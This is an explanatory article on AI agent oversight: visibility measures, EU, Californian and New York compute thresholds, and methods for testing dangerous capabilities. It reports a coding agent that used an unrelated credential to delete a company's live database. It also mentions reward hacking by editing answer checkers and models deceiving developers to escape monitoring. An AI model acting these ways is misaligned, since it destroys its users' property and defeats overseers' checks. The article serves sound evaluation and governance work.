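# Evaluations that identify high-risk AI agents and trigger closer oversight

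## AI agents, visibility and the role of evaluations

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards goals over many steps, usually through tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. People use agents to write and run code, search the web, make purchases and manage files. There are too many agents for anyone to watch them all closely, so developers and governments test AI systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They use the results to decide which agents need more monitoring, fuller records and tighter limits on their actions.

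### Agents and the models inside them

Most current agents are built around an underlying model, a trained system such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code that turn the model's outputs into actions and feed the results back to it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the early program AutoGPT as an example. A user enters a broad goal, and the program repeatedly has a language model write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Chan and colleagues do not count the bare model as an agent. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases as a system acts more directly in the world, over longer periods and with fewer instructions about how to proceed.

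In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the cloud provider Railway a command that deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Railway says it has restored the data.

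The model made a bad guess about how to fix a login problem. The other causes of the deletion were all outside the model: a key in a file, a tool that could send commands, and a cloud service that, according to Crane, required no confirmation. A chatbot built on the same model could have made the same guess, but a person would have had to read it and carry it out.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing about it. Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had warned that without a human in the loop, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in the second *International AI Safety Report* that agents' failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people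 have fewer chances to step in.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, decides whom to hire and then judges how the new staff perform. A bias in such an agent might show up only after years, or only when someone compares many companies that use similar agents. An agent can also start other agents to handle parts of its task, so switching off the original may leave the others running.

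### Three ways to see what agents do

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They want it for agents already in use, including those a company runs only internally, because tests before release cannot account for the tools and instructions that users add later. Such information is scarce. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reported that basic questions still had no clear answer, including who develops the most influential agents and in which domains people use them.

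Chan and colleagues propose three measures. One is agent identifiers, which show the other parties to an interaction that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan gives the example of a company that sends a bank its agent's ID when the agent makes a payment. The ID could come with what the paper calls an agent card, a description that might list the agent's tools and permissions, the people answerable for it, and evaluation results for its underlying model. The bank could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards.

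*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why agents need identifiers. The company that sells access to a model sees the calls that reach the model, but none of the agent's tools or outside actions, while someone who meets the agent on the internet sees its actions but not the customer account behind them. Without an identifier, neither can connect the actions to the account from their own observations. Each running copy of an agent may also need its own ID. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this because otherwise investigators cannot tell which of several identical copies took an action.

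Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Chan gives the everyday example of a spending limit, which holds any payment above a set amount until the user has reviewed it. Most of this monitoring has to be automated because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to keep up with. In the PocketOS case, a person was watching and it made no difference, whereas an automatic check that held every deletion for approval could have prevented the loss. Real-time monitoring works best where the rules are clear, such as a cap on spending or a ban on sending out confidential data. It works poorly for harm that nobody can recognise immediately.

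Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can later work out what happened and who was responsible. For instance, a user might find in last month's log that the agent renewed a contract without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record each use of a tool and its outcome, as well as the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Logs may need to be kept after an agent stops running, because some harms come to light long afterwards.

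Monitoring does not require logging. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages as soon as it detects them, and logging to one that keeps everyone's chats. Some business customers accept monitoring but refuse logging, and companies that sell access to models already offer some of these customers contracts that rule out logging.

### Why only some agents get the closest watch

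All of this costs money, and detailed logs cost the most because they take storage and skilled people to read them. The loss of privacy may be a bigger problem. If an agent handles a person's mail, money and files, a full record of what the agent does is close to a full record of the person. Chan and colleagues warn that governments, or the companies that run agents, could use such records for surveillance. They also worry about power, because if banks and other services admitted only agents from approved companies, users would have to take whatever agents those companies offered.

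Chan and colleagues respond to these drawbacks with the proposal that underlies this subject: "More comprehensive information collection may be justified for agents deemed to be high-risk". They say an agent could be deemed high-risk because of its evaluation results or its use in a high-risk domain. The "may" is deliberate, since they offer a range of options and call for more research into them rather than immediate adoption.

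Regulators have long used domain and size to decide what to oversee more closely. The American commodities regulator, for example, collects identifying information on traders who deal above a certain volume, and Chan and colleagues suggest that trading agents should be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. The EU's AI Act similarly requires automatic logs and effective human oversight only for high-risk systems. However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify what the log of an agent's session should contain.

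Sorting AI systems by domain can miss dangerous models. A model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever people can reach it, even in a homework helper. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made this point about the draft EU law in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that sufficiently dangerous capabilities can create risk in domains that look harmless, so someone has to examine the model as well as the setting.

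### Capability, propensity and risk

Evaluations can measure an agent's capability and its propensity, but neither is the same as risk. In the example of the deleted database, capability is the ability to write and send a deletion command, which any competent coding agent has. Propensity is the agent's tendency to send that command unasked when a login fails and a key is within reach. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on capability, propensity and the agent's surroundings. The same command would have destroyed nothing that anyone needed if the agent had been working in a sealed test copy.

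Bengio and colleagues separate the same factors when they analyse how people might lose control of AI systems. They further divide the surroundings into how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it is allowed to do.

Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model or agent can do something that would enable severe harm, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it has the chance to overstep. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that far more work has gone into capabilities, but it also gives a reason to measure both. The paper introduces tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, and these differences were predictable but would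 not have shown up in capability scores alone.

### Where the idea came from

The plan to tie safeguards to test results predates the proposal about agents. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set it out in a May 2023 paper. They asked developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and, through "alignment evaluations", for the propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. The results would feed into a risk assessment, which would guide decisions about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, and how tightly to secure it. For risky models, they suggested precautions including intensive AI-assisted monitoring, isolated computers, and close control over the model's access to networks and tools.

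They also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its own goals turn out to be bad. This rule of thumb helps to explain why capability tests came to dominate. Capability is the trigger, and evidence of good conduct is considered afterwards, as part of the case for releasing the model anyway. The rule is cautious, and it is also practical because good conduct is hard to prove. In their example, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

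Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed regulation centred on a similar pair of questions: which dangerous capabilities does a model have, and how controllable is it? Shevlane and colleagues had also urged developers to write internal policies for responding to evaluation results. Anthropic and OpenAI published such policies before the end of 2023. These policies are now usually called safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

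This origin shaped what the tests look for. By "extreme" risks, Shevlane and colleagues meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, and they explicitly excluded harm from models performing important tasks incompetently. The tests would have missed the PocketOS case on every count, since car-rental software is not an obviously high-risk domain, deleting a database takes no rare skill, and the damage was far too small.

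*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a December 2025 framework for governing agents, comes closer to catching such a case because it defines capability as any action an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, such as running code or changing documents. Systems with riskier capabilities get more scrutiny, so an agent that can delete cloud storage would attract attention regardless of how its model had scored.

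### From a test to a watched agent

Getting from an evaluation to closer oversight takes five steps. Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help criminals break into hospital networks.

1. The developer chooses what to test. It translates the fear into particular skills, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in server software, and decides which versions of the model to test and when.
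2. Testers measure those skills. They give the model tools and a practice network, and record how far it gets.
3. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. After weighing the evidence it assigns the model a risk rating.
4. Someone applies the rating to particular agents. The same model might run a clinic's booking assistant, which can open one calendar, and a security firm's agent, which has a command line and an open internet connection.
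5. The developer, or the company that runs the agent, sets the oversight. It decides whether the agent must carry an identifier, which actions a monitor may block, how much the log records and for how long, and which permissions to take away.

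## Which models are tested, and when

A thorough evaluation is slow and expensive. In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods, and they expect developers to supply specialist staff, engineers and plenty of computing power. Nobody could do this for every model that a company trains or a hobbyist modifies. Lawmakers and developers therefore begin with signs of danger that are cheaper to check, chiefly the amount of computation used in training.

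### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of calculations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 17 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 10²³ operations, one with 100 billion takes about 10²⁵, and one with 1 trillion takes about 10²⁶.

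Regulators use each of these figures as a threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must supply documentation, but the EU's AI Act requires safety tests only for models above 10²⁵. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, presumes that a model above this second threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. American states set the threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of California's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

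Lawmakers often use compute to decide which models a law covers, partly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and partly because it is convenient. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definition of a frontier model every year and to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A company budgets its compute before training starts, but it can't run a hacking test until it has a model.

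### What compute misses

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. It can contest the resulting classification by arguing that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

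Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. With better algorithms and data, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. The Act instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when such advances require it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, and the July text still has 10²⁵ operations. The threshold can therefore catch many unremarkable models and miss an efficient dangerous one.

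Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model a capable agent. California counts any later fine-tuning (further training on chosen material) and reinforcement learning by the developer towards the 10²⁶ total, but not tools, scaffolding or the computation that a model uses while working on a task. If a developer gives a model a command line and lets it try a thousand ways into a server instead of one, the model may become a much better hacker with no change in its training compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability because better scaffolding may bring out more later.

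Changes by other companies are even harder to catch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that.

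### Who must test and report

In California, a developer's duties also depend on its size. SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and report serious incidents, but does not have to provide a summary of risk assessments.

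Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford the paperwork. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future.

New York's governor and legislature agreed to align the state's law with California's, so the two are nearly identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law, SB 53, took effect a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

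| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of any size, with some relief for small firms | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
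| At release | Full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | Public report summarising risk assessments | Public report summarising risk assessments |
| Regular reports | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Every three months on internal use, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months on internal use, or on another schedule the state accepts |
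| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line.

The EU and California differ most over testing. The EU Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code or by persuading the Commission that another approach is adequate. California leaves the choice of tests to the company. A large developer writes its own thresholds and procedures into its framework and is then legally bound by them, so a vague framework leaves little to enforce.

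### Comparison with models already tested

Samwald and colleagues let developers do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The developer picks a "safe reference model" that it knows well. It can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it foresees no materially different route to harm and the new model scores no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in design, tools, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update.

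This makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that testers have already examined at length. But it relies heavily on quick benchmarks, which may miss an ability that shows up only with good tools and many attempts. Another gap is that a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

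### During training and before release

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run and expects developers to assess risk continuously from then on. Under the Code, developers run lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrates these with an imaginary company. The company tests its model each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles and after each stage of later training. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, the doublings trigger three rounds of tests.

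The imaginary company also tests before it gives more teams access to the model, connects new tools, or uses the model to run significant internal operations. An agent that works inside a company may have access to code and computers that customers can't reach, so a test just before release could come months too late. Early tests help only if they give warning while the model is still some way below the danger level.

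The full assessment comes before release. Developers who follow the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. They analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and assess it again. They should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can allow up to 15 extra business days if they are acting in good faith and send an interim report.

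OpenAI sorts its models in a similar way before deployment. It first decides which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability, then runs evaluations that need few enough resources to use widely. A low score can help rule out that level, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also weighs evidence from experts and from outside tests that need more resources.

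### Repeating the tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's governance framework is loose about timing, stating that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". The Code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, is stricter. It requires each company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment, though the company can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

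A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will stop being the developer's most capable model within a month. The first exception is only partly sensible, because testers can find better ways to bring out what an unchanged model can do.

The Code partly deals with this by requiring an earlier update whenever something materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, better test methods, or a serious incident can all do that. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish reassessing it before putting the changed version on the market. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

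Developers don't see many of the changes, because customers add their own tools and data. The Code counts new uses and integrations as possible grounds for reassessment, but the developer has to know about them to respond.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to download, are not exempt from testing if they exceed the compute thresholds. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, excuses many open-source developers from documentation duties, but not those whose models pose systemic risk. California and New York define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers open weights.

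Timing is the bigger problem. If a reassessment six months after release reveals a new danger, the developer can tell the AI Office but can't recall the copies. People can run those copies without monitoring, add any tools they like and train away the safeguards, usually without coming near the one-third threshold for modifiers. Testing before release is the last chance to stop the model from spreading, so it needs to cover what others could turn the model into. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse a model, and to check whether its safeguards survive attempts to train them away.

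### Models used only inside a company

The EU rules are least clear for models that never leave the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act also exempts other purely internal use, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The rules could therefore be read as either covering or excluding a powerful unreleased model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. The Commission should at least know that the model exists, because the duty to notify begins at the compute threshold.

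California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must say in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. If a model deceives the company to escape monitoring, the developer must report it when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public does not see the summaries or the individual incident reports, because both are exempt from the state's public records law.

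OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is a model circumventing oversight. Its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says is still the foundation of its approach, applies more broadly. It does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI requires safeguards for any model under development that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if it does not plan to release the model.

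## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Testers can't ask a model to attack a real hospital or grow a real pathogen, so they need a harmless task similar enough to indicate whether the model could do the dangerous one. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) presented an early set of such tests, which became a template for later ones.

### From a threat to a task

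An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system, what they want, and what they would have to do to get it. For example, it might describe a small criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The gang would have to get into the hospital's network, spread through it, and collect the money without getting caught.

The testers then look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most such gangs today. Suppose gangs can cheaply buy stolen passwords but rarely have a member who can get from one computer to the rest of the network. A model that can cross a network unaided would remove their main obstacle, while one that writes convincing scam emails would add little. Choosing the wrong bottleneck can make the evaluation useless, because a model can score 95% on a task that criminals never found difficult.

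Next, the testers build a task that stands in for the bottleneck. They might set up a practice network of 20 computers, put a secret string of text on the best-protected one, and give the model access to the worst-protected one. If the model returns the string, it reached the best-protected computer. A program can check the answer, and the test harms no one.

The practice network is easier to break into than a hospital's in some ways. It may have no security staff watching it, and its builders made sure that a way through exists. But a real hospital may run old equipment with well-known flaws that the testers didn't think to include.

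### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. Staff connect the model to a scaffold and try it on a small "dev set" of tasks. They fix failures caused by the setup, choose the scaffold that works best, and then run the model on a larger, separate set. Adjusting the scaffold on the scored tasks would inflate the model's results.

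A routine change of testing software can change a model's score. METR usually reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's switch from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed. On the same tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR thinks its old scaffold suited that model slightly better. Most of the other differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

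How hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous capability depends on the threat model. A small gang might have a few thousand dollars and an ordinary scaffold, while a government could hire specialists and retrain an open-weight model. Testers also need to switch off safeguards when they measure ability, because a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked that time.

Larger budgets do not always reveal much more capability. The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up an AI training program that people had already optimised heavily. The models made only small improvements. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed 16 hours of work for each further one per cent speedup.

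### Scores and human baselines

The simplest score is pass or fail, which suits a task like finding a hidden string. But many dangerous projects involve many steps, and a model that completes nine out of ten is much more worrying than one that fails at the start, so testers often also record how far a model got.

When scoring is automatic, a model may earn points without doing the task, for example by editing the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its records for signs of it using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR decides the score.

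A score also needs a human baseline. METR hires software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals with an average of about five years' experience and gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 61% of attempts by human professionals succeeded on HCAST, a large collection of tasks that supplies much of METR's test suite. Only 110 of its 189 tasks had at least one success. For the others, the task's author or someone familiar with the task has to guess how long it would take a professional.

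The right baseline depends on the threat. METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with the system, as a new contractor would, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. For the hospital gang, the useful baseline is what its members could do with a search engine and the hacking tools they already have.

### Question sets, agent tasks, expert exercises and uplift studies

The least expensive evaluation is a set of questions with known answers, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. Specialists have to write the questions, but a computer can then give them to a new model and grade the answers in hours, so question sets are good for quick screening. They measure knowledge and short pieces of reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could turn the answers into a working result.

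Automated agent tasks come closer to real work because the agent gets a goal, a computer and a limit on time or tokens, and has to work out how to reach the goal itself. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. These could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check for reward hacking.

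In an expert-led exercise, specialists work with the model on a realistic problem and judge how helpful it is. A virologist might spend two days asking it about a stalled experiment and then estimate how much time the advice would have saved. This can reveal a strength that nobody thought to write a question about. However, specialists are scarce and expensive, and another virologist might judge the model differently.

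Uplift studies measure a model's effect on people by randomly assigning some participants to work with the model and others to work without it, then comparing the results. They are the most direct test available when the threat model involves a person misusing AI. They are slow, and they need many participants because people differ so much in skill.

| Design | What it measures | Cost for each new model |
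|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and short reasoning | Hours of computing, once specialists have written the questions |
| Automated agent task | Whether an agent can finish a job alone | One to two weeks or more at METR, on top of the human baselines |
| Expert-led exercise | Whether specialists think the model's help would matter | Days or weeks of specialists' time |
| Uplift study | How much better people do with the model | Weeks or months, with many participants |

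### Biology: a controlled trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen people could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

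The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped more with some individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

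Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or they might have more than doubled it. A very large effect looks unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

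Question-based tests from the same period produced different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On several of the tests, novices with access came close to human experts or did better.

The difference arises because a language model can answer a written question but can't hold a pipette or notice that the cells look unhealthy. In the laboratory trial, models often produced wrong DNA sequences for one of the tasks, and novices would have had difficulty spotting the errors. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

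A developer that relied on the questions alone would have overestimated what a novice could do in a laboratory. But the trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. By then, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Developers can't run a trial like this before every release, so they have to infer from faster tests whether its findings hold for newer models.

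### Cybersecurity and repeated attempts

Cybersecurity is easier to test because the real activity happens on a computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. The best models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Those figures are a year old, and models released since are considerably better at hacking.

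An average success rate can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent can try again. Suppose it has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain server on each try. Its chance of failing once is 98%. If the tries are independent, its chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, so its chance of getting in at least once is about 87%. In general, with success chance p per try and k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

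1 − (1 − p)^k

At 2% per try, ten tries give an 18% chance, 35 tries about 51%, and 200 tries 98%.

A person copying commands from a chatbot would probably give up long before the hundredth attempt, but an agent can keep trying all night, or a hundred copies of it can each try once. The agent can also tell whether an attempt succeeded by checking whether it has access to the server. If each attempt costs $5 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $250 on average, which is cheap for a gang that hopes to collect a large ransom.

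Testers who make only a few attempts may miss an ability that an agent shows only rarely. If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, six runs will all fail about 89% of the time. A developer that wants to rule out rare successes has to run the task many more times, or score the intermediate steps to see how close the failed runs came.

The formula overstates the danger when attempts are not independent. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help mainly on the tasks with mixed results. An average success rate of 2% across 100 hospital networks could mean a 2% chance at every network, or certain success at two of them and no chance at the other 98. In the second case, an agent that keeps attacking one of the 98 will never get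 in, but criminals willing to rob any hospital can try all 100 and get into the two vulnerable ones.

Some models can occasionally complete many more tasks than they can complete reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked at METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would take people an estimated eight hours or more. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The figure of 14 is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, while a company that wants to hand over its programming may care more about the four.

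A failed break-in attempt in the real world usually has consequences, such as setting off an alarm or locking an account. This is much of why monitoring helps against agents that retry. If each try has a 2% chance of success, a monitor that stops the agent after ten tries instead of 100 cuts the chance of a break-in from 87% to 18%, even though the model is just as capable.

### Autonomy and AI research

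Developers also test whether a model can carry out long projects alone, especially AI research. A model that could do AI research unaided might help developers build stronger models so quickly that testing could no longer keep pace.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write the curve is

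P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

In a January 2026 note, METR explained that an eight-hour horizon describes how much human work a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work alone. The model is usually much faster than a human.

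| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

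METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year and roughly threefold in the six months that the EU's Code of Practice allows between reports on a developer's best models.

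The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single model's figure. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, METR said that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

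This complicates safety frameworks, because a developer checking whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold needs that model's own figure, which is the less reliable of the two. If the threshold were 16 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 could have been well below or far above it.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for those systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

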